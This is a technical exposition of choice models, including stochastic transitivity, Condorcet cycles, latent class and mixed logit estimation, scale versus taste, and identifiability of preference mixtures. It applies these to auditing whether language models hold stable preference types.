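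One utility function with equal noise on every option implies the strong form, because the choice probability then depends only on the utility gap and rises with it. The A–C gap is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, so it can't be smaller than either. The result holds for both the logit and normal formulas. It also holds with a constant bonus for the first-listed option if the researcher pools both orders equally, because the pooled probability still rises with the gap.

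With a different variance for each option, the strong form can fail. Let A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Thurstone's formula gives

P(A over B) = Φ(1 / √0.5) ≈ 0.92

P(B over C) = Φ(1 / √9.25) ≈ 0.63

P(A over C) = Φ(2 / √9.25) ≈ 0.74

The strong form requires the last figure to be at least 0.92. It falls well short because even a gap of 2 is small compared with the noise in C. This example has only one set of utilities, so a violation of the strong form is not in itself evidence of a second type.

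Two types can produce the same three numbers. Suppose the mean utilities of A and B are still 2 and 1, and all three options have a standard deviation of 0.5. If C's mean utility is −2 in 62% of calls and 2.35 in the other 38%, the pooled probabilities are again 0.92, 0.63 and 0.74. In the first case the respondent's utility for C is noisy, while in the second it is fairly stable within each type but differs between types. The researcher can't distinguish the two cases from these three probabilities, however many fresh calls they make.

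Mazeika and colleagues make the looser assumption that each outcome has its own variance, and the first version of their paper also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. Their model can therefore fit data that violate the strong form, so a good fit doesn't show that the strong form holds.

Unequal variances don't permit everything, though. They still imply the weak form, because the option with the higher mean always has a probability above one half. They also imply an intermediate condition, moderate stochastic transitivity, under which P(A over C) must be at least as large as the smaller of the other two probabilities. To see why, write s(AB) for √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)), and z(AB) for the gap between the means of A and B divided by s(AB). If z is the smaller of z(AB) and z(BC), then

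μ(A) − μ(C) = z(AB) × s(AB) + z(BC) × s(BC) ≥ z × [s(AB) + s(BC)] ≥ z × s(AC)

The last step holds because s(AC) is never larger than s(AB) + s(BC), as squaring both sides confirms. Dividing by s(AC) then shows that z(AC) is at least z, and a higher z means a higher probability.

The earlier example of two opposite types lies at the edge of this condition, since all of its probabilities are 70%. A single utility function can match those probabilities as closely as we like. For example, means of 0, −52 and −5,240, with standard deviations of 1, 100 and 10,000, give 70% on all three pairs after rounding. An analyst should be suspicious of these standard deviations, because we wouldn't expect a respondent's noise to grow a hundredfold from one option to the next. But the formula allows them, so even a nearly perfect fit to the probabilities can hide a type that ranks all the options in reverse.

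### Condorcet's orderings and the triangle condition

Violations of the weak form rule out every model with one utility function and normal noise. They do not rule out preferences that are perfectly orderly at each moment. The Marquis de Condorcet described the reason in 1785, in connection with voting. Suppose three voters rank three candidates as follows, from best to worst:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
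- C, A, B

Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle even though no individual voter's do.

The same can happen within one individual. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a professor whose student offers her two meeting places at a time. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and ranking the meeting places by distance from each building happens to give Condorcet's three orderings. Over the three days, she picks the same place from each pair two thirds of the time, but these majority choices form a cycle, and the student wonders if she is irrational. For a language model, the three orderings might come from three personas or three lines of reasoning.

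There is a limit to how strong such a circle can be. Consider the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A". In any ordering of the three options, at least one of the statements is true and at most two are. All three together would form a cycle, and if all three were false, there would be a cycle in the other direction. A respondent who draws an ordering at random before each choice must therefore satisfy

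1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle condition. If the three probabilities are equal, none can exceed two thirds, and Condorcet's orderings reach that limit exactly when each has weight one third. If a respondent chose in the direction of the cycle 80% of the time on every pair, the three probabilities would sum to 2.4, which no mixture of orderings can produce.

Choices that look sensible can also violate the condition. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a second professor who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The favourites are in a consistent order and the weak form holds. But the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so the second professor, unlike the first, can't be choosing from a changing set of orderings. That would require choosing A over C at least 80% of the time.

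For up to five options, the triangle condition is both necessary and sufficient, so if the probabilities satisfy it for every three options, some mixture of orderings can produce them all. With six or more options, the condition is no longer sufficient. The probabilities for 500 outcomes could satisfy it on every triple even though no mixture of orderings could produce them. A single true violation would still rule out every mixture.

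Mazeika and colleagues' method of choosing pairs leaves few triples to test. If their 8,965 pairs had been chosen at random, only about 7,700 of the 20.7 million possible triples would have data on all three pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applies the same utility model to 144 scenarios but covers all 10,296 pairs, with ten answers to each. The test could therefore cover all 487,344 triples, but the paper instead measures coherence by how often the fitted utilities predict which option gets more than half the answers.

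### Testing the condition on real choices

Observed shares can fall outside the limits by chance. If each of Condorcet's pairs gets 20 answers, the standard error of the sum is about 0.18, so an observed sum of 2.1 is not unusual when the true sum is exactly 2. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test all the inequalities together, using a distribution designed for data near the edge of the permitted region.

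They also warn against counting violations. They re-examined a 1969 experiment by Amos Tversky, who had chosen eight students because they seemed to make intransitive choices among five gambles. One student's choices violated six of the 20 inequalities for five options, but all six violations were small, and the p-value was 0.34. Another student violated only one inequality but had a lower p-value, 0.20. Counting preference cycles is a similarly weak test of whether one utility function is enough. Mazeika and colleagues report a low rate of cycles, but two types with opposite rankings and unequal weights would produce no majority cycles.

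In their own experiment, Regenwetter and colleagues gave 18 students three sets of five gambles and had them choose 20 times between every pair in a set. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the triangle condition by more than chance would explain, and both came from the same student. In simulations with the same number of choices, the test rejected the mixture model for 77% of 1,000 randomly chosen alternatives that broke the condition, so it was strong enough to detect violations. People's choices in these experiments were mostly consistent with orderings that varied from one moment to the next.

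Their analysis depends on the choices being independent. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that it assumes the decision maker samples from the mixture anew on each choice. People may remember their earlier choices, so Regenwetter and colleagues put other gambles between the repetitions. Fresh calls to a language model meet the assumption more easily than tasks within one session.

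The mixture model does not account separately for errors in recording or expressing a preference. An error rate that is the same for every pair does not cause a false violation, because it moves the sum towards 1.5 and away from both limits. Errors concentrated on one pair can cause one. Suppose a language model firmly ranks A above B above C, but refuses to compare A with C in 40% of trials. If each refusal counts as half a vote for each option, A's share against C is 80%. The sum is then 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, which seems to reject every mixture of orderings even though the language model always has the same ordering.

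Regenwetter and colleagues advise researchers to let people say that they are indifferent, since a forced choice is recorded as a preference even when there is none. The prompt in *Utility Engineering* allows only "A" or "B" as an answer.

The three kinds of model are nested. One utility function with equal noise is a special case of one with unequal noise, which is a special case of a mixture of orderings, because each draw of the random utilities puts the options in some order. A pattern that rules out a broader model also rules out the narrower ones. Passing the triangle test doesn't show that a language model has several types, since a single noisy utility function also passes it. The table assumes normal noise and no sampling error in the percentages.

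| A over B, B over C, A over C | Conditions violated | One utility, equal noise | One utility, unequal noise | Any mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73%, 73%, 89% | None | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 92%, 63%, 74% | Strong | Rejected | Possible | Possible |
| 70%, 70%, 60% | Strong, moderate | Rejected | Rejected | Possible |
| 67%, 67%, 33% (Condorcet) | Strong, moderate, weak | Rejected | Rejected | Possible |
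| 90%, 90%, 70% | Strong, moderate, triangle | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| 80%, 80%, 20% | Strong, moderate, weak, triangle | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

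## How latent class models separate types from noise

Tests on pooled probabilities can reject a single utility function, but they can't show how many preference types a model has or how common each one is, because pooling discards the record of which answers came from the same respondent (here, a session). A latent class model uses that record. It assumes that a session's type stays fixed while the noise changes with every task, so an analyst can estimate the two separately.

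### Multiplying within a class before averaging

The likelihood is the probability that a statistical model gives to the answers the researcher observed. Fitting the model means finding the parameters that make this probability as large as possible. For one session with answers y₁, y₂ and so on, a latent class model gives

L = Σₖ w(k) × Πₜ P(yₜ given k)

Here w(k) is the weight of class k, the share of all sessions that belong to it, and P(yₜ given k) is the logit probability of the answer to task t under that class's utilities. The formula multiplies these probabilities across the session's tasks within each class, then averages these products over the classes, weighted by w(k). Analysts usually sum the logarithm of L over all sessions and call the result the log-likelihood. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*,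 write it next to the log-likelihood of a plain logit model, which differs only in lacking the weighted sum over classes.

Suppose each session has ten tasks, and A is the cautious option in all of them. Half the sessions belong to a type that chooses A in 80% of tasks, and half to a type that chooses it in 20%. In logit terms, the types have utility gaps of +1.39 and −1.39. Alternatively, there could be a single type that chooses A 50% of the time. In either case, A gets half of all the answers.

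Suppose a session has seven A's and three B's in a particular order. The type that prefers A produces that sequence with probability 0.8⁷ × 0.2³, or 0.00168, and the type that prefers B produces it with probability 0.2⁷ × 0.8³, or 0.0000066. The average of the two is 0.00084. If we averaged the types' probabilities for each task first, each answer would have a probability of 0.5, and any sequence of ten answers would have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or 0.00098. This is the same likelihood that the rival account gives. Averaging first amounts to drawing a new type for every task, which turns the differences between types into noise within the session.

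The two accounts predict different spreads in the number of A's per session. With a single type that chooses A 50% of the time, the variance of the count is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. With two types, the variance within each type is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6. The types' means are 8 and 2, each 3 away from the overall mean of 5, which adds 3² = 9 and brings the total variance to 10.6. With two types, the answers to any two tasks in a session also have a correlation of 0.36, because the variance between types in the chance of choosing A (0.3² = 0.09) is 36% of the total variance of one answer (0.25). With a single type, the correlation is zero.

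With one task per session, the two accounts cannot be distinguished, because under both, a choice of A has probability 0.5 and variance 0.25. This is the simplest case of a more general limit on what can be learned from isolated comparisons.

### Which type a session belongs to

Once the types have utilities and weights, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a session belongs to each type, called the posterior probability of membership. The weights are equal here, so only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters. For seven A's and three B's, the ratio is (0.8/0.2)⁷ × (0.2/0.8)³ = 4⁴ = 256, so the probability that the session belongs to the type that prefers A is 256/257, or 99.6%.

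| A's in ten tasks | Share of sessions, two types | Share of sessions, one type at 50% | Probability of belonging to the type that prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6% | 24.6% | 50% |
| 6 | 4.7% | 20.5% | 94.1% |
| 7 | 10.1% | 11.7% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 15.1% | 4.4% | 99.98% |
| 9 | 13.4% | 1.0% | 99.998% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 0.1% | 99.9999% |

Counts below five mirror those above it. If there are two types, a session with seven A's almost certainly belongs to the type that prefers A, but such sessions are slightly more common when there is only one type. The membership probability is calculated on the assumption that the types exist, so finding that nearly every session has a membership probability above 99% does not show that they do. Evidence for the types has to come from the whole distribution of counts, especially from how few sessions fall in the middle.

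A simpler approach skips the probabilities and sorts respondents by rule, for example by calling anyone who chooses A twice in a row an A type. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, point out that many experiments on cooperation do this, usually with only two questions, and that slips then get counted as types. In the ten-task example, a session of the type that prefers A would choose A in both of its first two tasks 64% of the time, A once and B once 32% of the time, and B in both 4% of the time. Sorting by rule would therefore produce a sizeable "undecided" type that does not exist.

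Anwar and his co-authors fit a mixture model, which estimates the types and the error rate together. Their players chose in sequence whether to cooperate, and some did not know their place in the sequence. Most behaved as free riders, and about 30% fitted a theory in which players cooperate to encourage those who come after them. The researchers took their candidate types from economic theory, so for the types, they had to estimate only how common each one was. Researchers who study language models seldom have a theory that predicts which types to expect, so they must also estimate each type's utilities.

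### Estimation by expectation-maximization

If we knew which type each session belonged to, we could fit a separate logit model to each type. Since we don't, expectation-maximization starts from a guess at the types' utilities and weights and alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current utilities and weights to compute each session's probability of belonging to each type. The maximization step refits each type's utilities, counting each session in proportion to its probability of belonging to that type, and sets the type's weight to the average of those probabilities.

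Suppose we have a very large number of sessions whose counts match the two-type column of the table, and we start by guessing that the types have equal weights and choose A 60% and 40% of the time. Under this guess, a session with seven A's has only an 84% probability of belonging to the type that prefers A, so we count 5.8 A's out of 8.4 tasks toward that type and the rest toward the other. Adding these up over all sessions moves the estimates from 60% and 40% to 75.8% and 24.2%. Because the new estimates are further apart, we can assign most sessions to a type with more certainty, and a second round gives 79.9% and 20.1%, close to the true 80% and 20%.

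No round lowers the likelihood, but the procedure can stop at a local optimum, where the likelihood is higher than at nearby parameters but not the highest overall. It can also get stuck at a worse point. If we start by guessing 50% for both types, every session gets a membership probability of one half, both types are refitted to the same pooled data, and the estimates never move. Analysts therefore run the procedure from many random starting points and keep the best result. Two good runs may return the same types with their numbers swapped, which is harmless unless an analyst averages the runs without noticing and gets 50% for both types.

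The same problem affects more elaborate mixture models. *Bayesian estimator for Logit Mixtures with inter- and intra-consumer heterogeneity* proposes an alternative to maximum simulated likelihood, partly because the likelihood can have several peaks and the amount of computation becomes large as the sample grows.

### How many types?

The likelihood can't settle the number of types, because an extra type never makes the best fit worse. Information criteria charge a price for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

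AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × (number of parameters)

BIC = −2 × log-likelihood + ln(N) × (number of parameters)

where N is the number of observations, and the analyst picks the model with the lowest value. BIC charges more per parameter once N reaches eight, so it tends to select fewer types.

In the ten-task example, a two-type model needs three parameters (two choice probabilities and a weight), while a one-type model needs a single parameter. If the two-type account is true, it raises the log-likelihood by an average of about 1.28 per session. Over ten sessions, this better fit lowers the BIC by about 26, while the two extra parameters raise it by 2 × ln(10) ≈ 4.6. Ten sessions of ten tasks would therefore usually be enough to choose two types over one, but no number of one-task sessions would be.

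It isn't obvious whether N should be the number of sessions or the number of answers. Ten answers from one session are not ten independent pieces of evidence about types, which suggests counting sessions, but many analysts count answers. Hancock and Buckell evidently do, since their published BIC values match the 24,372 choices made by their 2,031 respondents. In the example, counting answers would double the penalty to 9.2 without changing the result, but it could change the result of a closer comparison. Another problem is that if a type has a weight of zero, its utilities can take any value without affecting the fit, which violates an assumption behind the usual derivations of both criteria.

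A more direct check uses held-out data. The researcher fits the types on some sessions, then infers the type of each new session from nine of its answers and predicts the tenth. With the two types of the example, the prediction would be right about 79% of the time, while with a single type at 50% it could do no better than chance. But accurate prediction doesn't establish that there are types, because state dependence also makes earlier answers useful for predicting later ones.

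Very small classes are especially suspect. Among the 200 sessions in the example, about eleven would contain ten A's and another eleven would contain ten B's by chance. A fit with four types might group these sessions into two small classes, one that always chooses A and one that always chooses B. The logit formula would give both classes enormous utility gaps, because it makes a choice certain only when the gap is infinite. An auditor might find such a class alarming, even though no session in the example had more than an 80% chance of choosing A.

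Naming the classes adds another risk. Hancock and Buckell object that researchers often name a class after the people most likely to belong to it, then write as if everyone with those traits belonged. For instance, a class that occurs more often under a "cautious banker" prompt may also include sessions without that prompt, so it is not the same as the cautious banker persona.

The class weights can depend on observable features. *Attitudes and Latent Class Choice Models using Machine Learning* (Torres Lahoz, Pereira and colleagues, 2023) uses people's characteristics and attitudes to predict their class in a study of car-sharing subscriptions in Copenhagen. Its likelihood has only one choice per person, so it can distinguish the classes only through this outside information and the assumed formulas. For a language model, the equivalent information would be the prompt, the listing order or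 the temperature. This information can show that choices differ between two prompts even when each session has one task, but it can't separate two types that occur under the same prompt.

### When preferences vary continuously

Types may not be the right description at all. In a mixed logit model, each respondent has its own utilities, drawn from a distribution over the whole population. If u stands for a full set of utilities and f(u) for their distribution, the likelihood of one session is

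L = ∫ [Πₜ P(yₜ given u)] f(u) du

The product over tasks is again inside the average over respondents. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, treat the latent class model as the special case in which u takes only a few values. In most applications f(u) is continuous, often normal.

The ten-task example shows how hard it is to distinguish types from continuous variation between sessions. Suppose there are no types, and the utility gap between A and B varies from session to session along a bell-shaped curve (a logistic distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.8). A session's chance of choosing A is then equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Each count of A's from zero to ten has a one in eleven chance of occurring, the variance of the count is 10, and the correlation between two tasks is 0.33. Two types produce a similar variance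 (10.6) and correlation (0.36). A high correlation between tasks therefore shows that sessions differ in a way that lasts across tasks, but not that they fall into groups.

The two accounts again differ most in the middle of the distribution. Exactly five A's occur in 9.1% of sessions under continuous variation and in 2.6% under two types. The log-likelihoods differ by an average of about 0.13 per session, a tenth of the 1.28 that separates two types from one, so a researcher would need roughly ten times as many sessions to distinguish continuous variation from two types. If the variation is continuous, an information criterion may still select two types in a small sample and three or four in a larger one, with each new type covering another part of the distribution.

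McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model arbitrarily closely. Economists often cite this flexibility as a reason to use mixed logit. For an audit it is also a drawback, because fitting a model that can fit almost anything reveals little about why choices vary. The proof also doesn't specify which distribution to use for f(u). A single normal distribution has only one peak, so if it were fitted to the two types in the example, it would place many sessions near indifference, where there are none.

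Preferences could also vary within a respondent. An extended mixed logit gives respondent n the utilities

u(n, t) = m(n) + d(n, t)

on task t, where m(n) is what the respondent usually wants and d(n, t) is a temporary departure that the model redraws for every task. This makes estimation much harder. A session that always has an 80% chance of choosing A looks exactly like one with a 95% chance on some tasks and 65% on others, if the two kinds of task are equally common and the researcher can't see which is which. Only tasks with different utility gaps can distinguish them, and then only through the precise shape of the curve that relates gaps to choices.

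Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, tested how well several estimation methods recover variation in taste between and within people. They simulated data with 31 forms of variation and ran more than 16,000 estimations. All the methods captured variation between people when the sample was large enough. When tastes also varied within each person, only the most computationally intensive method separated the two sources adequately, and its run times were very long. The simulations also confirmed how much repeated choices help, and suggested that these models need more data than researchers commonly assume.

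This difficulty is less damaging than it looks for the question of stable types. A passing change of taste and a random slip both count as within-session noise, since a fixed set of utilities explains neither. An analyst can therefore estimate how much sessions differ without separating the two. A change of taste that lasts for several tasks and then fades does cause a problem, because a latent class model allows only for stable types and independent noise, and such a change is neither.

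### Separate types for separate attributes

Each latent class specifies a full set of preferences. For example, a model with two classes might have one for respondents who care about price but not quality, and another for those who care about quality but not price. It would then have no class for respondents who care about both or neither.

Hancock and Buckell illustrate the problem with ten simulated patients who each chose between drugs 50 times. The patients differed in their sensitivity to both price and quality, and the two sensitivities were almost uncorrelated. A two-class model captured the difference in sensitivity to quality, with coefficients of about 0.25 and 2.25, but captured little of the difference in sensitivity to price, with coefficients of about −0.5 and −0.7.

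An alternative, the discrete mixture model, gives each attribute its own set of types. Each respondent draws one of two price sensitivities and, independently, one of two quality sensitivities, which makes four combinations. Six attributes with two types each would make 64. The number of parameters grows much more slowly because the combinations share the same coefficients. A generalised version adds "boosts" that make chosen combinations more common. It is the same as the discrete mixture when the boosts are zero, and it becomes a latent class model as the boosts for matching combinations grow very large.

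They compared the models on three simulated populations of 1,000 respondents. A log-likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

| Simulated population | Latent class (two classes) | Discrete mixture | Generalised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations equally common | −10,264 | −10,073 | −10,058 |
| Half care only about price, half only about quality | −10,060 | −10,102 | −10,042 |
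| As above, but 10% care about both or neither | −10,152 | −10,111 | −9,996 |

The latent class model beat the discrete mixture only when the population consisted entirely of the two bundles. The discrete mixture did better when as little as 10% of the population fell outside them.

The models differed far more on real data, in which 2,031 American smokers each made 12 choices between cigarettes, e-cigarettes and neither. The BIC was 74,522 for plain logit, 66,827 for two latent classes, 59,653 for the discrete mixture and 58,170 for the generalised version. The gap is large, but the latent class model had only two classes, while the discrete mixture had 32 combinations. A model with three latent classes would have had 24 parameters, the same number as the generalised version, and would have made for a fairer comparison. The results are good evidence that smokers' tastes do not fall into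 two classes, but weaker evidence against latent class models in general.

Language models could easily have this kind of structure. Sessions might vary in caution and, independently, in how much the model leans towards the first-listed option. A model with two latent classes would have to tie caution to position bias or ignore one of them. A discrete mixture could split sessions separately on each trait, which would let the researcher set aside the variation in position bias and look at the variation in caution alone.

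### Taste and scale

Two classes can differ in their preferences or only in how consistently they choose. If a model prefers A to B by 2 units of utility and answers with a single token, it picks A 88% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at a temperature of 2. A researcher who pooled sessions from both temperatures without recording the temperature of each might fit two classes with utility gaps of 2 and 1 and report that one type prefers A to B twice as strongly as the other, even though the underlying scores are the same at both temperatures.

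Such a split would be harder to detect than the one in the ten-task example, because the correlation between two tasks would be only about 0.04. It would also leave a recognisable pattern once the tasks covered many options. If the classes differ only in scale, every utility gap in one class, including any bonus for the first-listed option, is the same multiple of the corresponding gap in the other. Temperature also rescales this bonus. Hess and Train criticise researchers who exempt constant terms like this one from the scale, since a change in scale by definition affects everything in the utility function.

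Magidson and Vermunt proposed scale-adjusted latent classes in 2005 as a remedy. Each session belongs to a preference class k and also to a scale class j, and the choice probability becomes

P(A over B given k and j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(j) × [u(k, A) − u(k, B)]))

The likelihood is the product across tasks for each combination of k and j, averaged over the combinations. With five options, two preference classes and two scale classes, the model has 11 parameters if scale and preference vary independently (eight utilities, one ratio of scales and two weights). Four unrestricted classes would need 19. Having fewer parameters is useful if the restriction is true, and the sessions at two temperatures would then count as one preference type with two scales.

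Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that such results should not be read as separating scale from taste. A respondent with a low scale is indistinguishable from one who cares less about everything, and if scale and utilities both vary at random across respondents, researchers can estimate only how their product varies. Adding a scale term may improve the fit, but it also gives the product a more flexible distribution, which could explain the improvement.

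They show this with 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. The table gives their results when tastes for time and cost follow lognormal distributions, which allow only positive values.

| Tastes for time and cost | Separate random scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | No | 2 | −11,379 |
| Same for everyone | Yes | 3 | −10,257 |
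| Vary independently | No | 4 | −9,463 |
| Vary independently | Yes | 5 | −9,326 |
| Vary with correlation | No | 5 | −9,327 |
| Vary with correlation | Yes | 6 | −9,324 |

When a model treats people's tastes for time and money as independent, adding a random scale, which lets some people choose more consistently than others, improves the log-likelihood by 136. The estimated variation in scale is large and highly significant. Letting the two tastes correlate instead fits equally well with the same number of parameters, and adding a random scale to that model improves the fit by no more than simulation error. Model fit therefore can't show whether some people choose more consistently or care more about both time and money.

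The result also depends on the assumed distribution. When Hess and Rose used normal distributions for the correlated tastes, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood by 307. With lognormal distributions, it improved by 3. The product of two lognormal variables is itself lognormal, so the scale term adds no flexibility in that case.

Hess and Train's objection applies to scale-adjusted classes too. They note that ordinary latent classes already allow differences in scale, because one class can have larger utilities than another. The scale adjustment adds variation in scale within each preference class, but the estimated scale will also absorb any other variation within the class that moves all the utilities together. A model with a separate, unrestricted class for every combination of preference and scale would be even more flexible.

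Some researchers still report variation in tastes and in scale separately. Kettlewell, Walker and Yoo (2024), in *Alternative Models of Preference Heterogeneity for Elicited Choice Probabilities*, randomly assigned people in Australia either to choose between vehicles or to state their probability of choosing each one. The two formats gave broadly similar results, but the stated probabilities revealed more variation in tastes and made the estimation more stable. The researchers concluded that both tastes and scale varied substantially. By Hess and Rose's argument, the conclusion about scale depends on the distributions Kettlewell and colleagues assumed, even when people state probabilities.

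Stated probabilities would still be attractive for language models, since an answer of "80%" contains more information than a single answer of "A". But the models in Foster's experiments could rarely choose with a probability specified in the prompt, so there is little reason to expect their stated probabilities to match how often they choose each option. The token probabilities of open-weight models avoid this problem, at least for answers without reasoning.

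Hess and Rose recommend explaining differences in scale with something measured separately from the choices. This is difficult with people, but a researcher who runs a language model usually knows the temperature and can change it. For one-token answers, the researcher therefore doesn't need to estimate a scale class, and any differences between sessions at the same temperature must have another source. This works less well when the model reasons before answering, because temperature also affects the reasoning.

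A difference in the direction of a preference is better evidence of distinct types than a difference in its strength. A change in scale can move a choice probability closer to 50% or further from it, but not across it. If one class chooses A over B 88% of the time and another 73%, they may differ only in consistency. Scale alone can't explain the difference between the types in the ten-task example, at 80% and 20%.

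## What data are needed to recover stable types

Types that disagree about which option is better are the easiest to tell apart from noise, but finding them still takes the right kind of data. Mazeika and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster, and Goli and Singh all used fresh calls, which give one answer each. For such data, a mixture model has the form

P(A over B) = Σₖ w(k) × P(A over B given k)

where w(k) is the weight of type k. The formula has no product across tasks, because nothing links one answer to another.

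A fit to answers from fresh calls therefore can't show that a type lasts longer than one answer, and often it can't show what the types are.

### Different types, identical choice shares

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four options. In one population, half the respondents rank the options A, B, C, D from best to worst, and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. In both populations, everyone prefers both A and B to either C or D, and respondents split evenly on A against B and on C against D, so the two populations have the same choice shares on all six pairs.

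The two populations differ in how respondents' choices on the two pairs are correlated. Suppose A and B are good outcomes, C and D are bad ones, and AI systems fare better under A than B and under C than D. In the first population, half the respondents choose the option that is better for AI systems in both pairs, and the other half choose it in neither. In the second, every respondent chooses it in exactly one pair. Only the first population contains a type that consistently puts the interests of AI systems first, and an auditor could find it only by asking the same respondent about both pairs. The last column of the table adds a third population with the same choice shares.

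| | ABCD and BADC | ABDC and BACD | All four orders, 25% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| C over D | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A or B over C or D | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A over B and C over D, same respondent | 50% | 0% | 25% |

Two linked answers per respondent are enough to separate these populations, even when respondents make mistakes. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, 82% of respondents in the first population will side with AI systems either both times or neither time, compared with 18% in the second. A few dozen respondents would usually be enough to tell which population they came from.

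The parameters in this example are not identifiable from the choice shares, meaning that more than one set of parameter values could have produced the same distribution of data. More fresh calls would not fix this, because the ambiguity would remain even if the researcher knew the choice probabilities exactly. Some ambiguities of this kind are harmless. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) notes that adding the same random amount to all of a respondent's utilities changes none of its choices. In the four-option example, however, the ambiguity affects what the auditor wants to know.

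Larger menus don't help here, because from any menu that contains both A and B, half of each population picks A and half picks B. Li and colleagues point out that rankings of any three of the options also have the same distribution in the first two populations. Lin (2020), in *Random Non-Expected Utility*, cites an example of this problem that Barberá and Pattanaik published in 1986. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Fishburn with showing in 1998 that choice probabilities generally don't determine the distribution of preferences.

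Stronger assumptions about preferences can make choice shares sufficient to determine the distribution of types. For choices between lotteries, it is enough to assume that every respondent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. Lin shows that the shares may not determine the distribution under looser theories of choice. In one of his examples, two types agree on which lotteries are better than a certain prize and which are worse, but rank the lotteries differently within each group. Swapping the two types' rankings of the worse lotteries creates two new types without changing any choice share, much as in the four-option example.

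Lin also shows that choice shares can be consistent with a population of expected-utility maximisers even if nobody in the population is one. So the lottery results of Mazeika and colleagues, in which pooled utilities are close to expected utilities, don't show that the choices in each call maximised expected utility.

Other assumptions give a unique answer by ruling out the possibility at issue. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* describes Suleymanov's (2024) branching independence assumption, which requires the order of a respondent's top options to be unrelated to the order of the rest. In the four-option example, this would select the population in which all four orders are equally common. An auditor who adopted it would be assuming from the start that no type consistently sides with AI systems more often than chance would produce. Lin's alternative is to collect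 more data. For one class of preferences over lotteries with three prizes, he shows that the joint distribution of three two-option choices by the same respondent determines the types.

### What the theorems guarantee

Each respondent in the four-option example always makes the same choice from a given pair. Choice shares carry more information about noisy types that follow the logit formula, because the formula restricts which combinations of probabilities a type can have across pairs.

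*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) studies respondents who rank all the options. The Plackett–Luce model extends the logit formula to rankings. In this model, a respondent builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing one of the remaining options, each with a chance proportional to its strength. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a mixture of k types isn't identifiable with 2k − 1 or fewer options, even from full rankings. For two types, this means three options or fewer. The proof uses types that treat every option except A alike, so that a ranking of three options is informative only about A's position. Each type then comes down to three probabilities, and any four such types must be linearly dependent. Zhao and colleagues turn that dependence into two different mixtures that produce the same rankings.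 Putting numbers into their construction gives this example, in which B and C are always equally strong:

| | Types (chance of ranking A first) | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 20% of respondents (20%), 80% of respondents (60%) | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Second mixture | 70% of respondents (40%), 30% of respondents (80%) | 52% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

An option liked as much as the other two would come first a third of the time. A fifth of the respondents in the first mixture therefore like A less than B or C, while nobody in the second mixture does. Even unlimited full rankings of these three options couldn't show whether such a group exists.

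More types can be recovered when the rankings include more options. Two types are identifiable from full rankings of four or more options. For m ≥ 6 options, up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types are generically identifiable, meaning that the exceptions have measure zero among the possible parameter values, so a randomly chosen mixture would almost never be one. The limit is two types for six options, six for eight and 24 for ten. Zhao and colleagues warn about a 2008 study that fitted four voting blocs to an Irish election with five candidates. Neither guarantee covers that case, so a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

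Fresh calls usually supply pairwise comparisons, which contain less information than rankings. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), calls mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze". But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that with at least five options, two Bradley–Terry types are generically identifiable, up to swapping their labels, from the share of choices each option gets in every pair.

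Counting equations suggests why five options are the minimum. With n options, each of the two types has n − 1 free utilities, and the mixture has one free weight, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns. The data supply one share for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four options give seven unknowns and only six shares, while five options give nine unknowns and ten shares. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so Zhang and colleagues used computer algebra to check that no other mixture gives the same shares as one particular mixture of five options. They then used a theorem from algebraic geometry to extend the result to nearly all mixtures.

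The theorem does not apply to the four-option example for two reasons. The example has too few options, and its choices never vary. The logit formula can produce such choices only if utility gaps are infinite, and the theorem assumes they are finite. Adding a fifth option that everyone ranks last would fix the first problem but not the second, and the two populations would still have identical shares.

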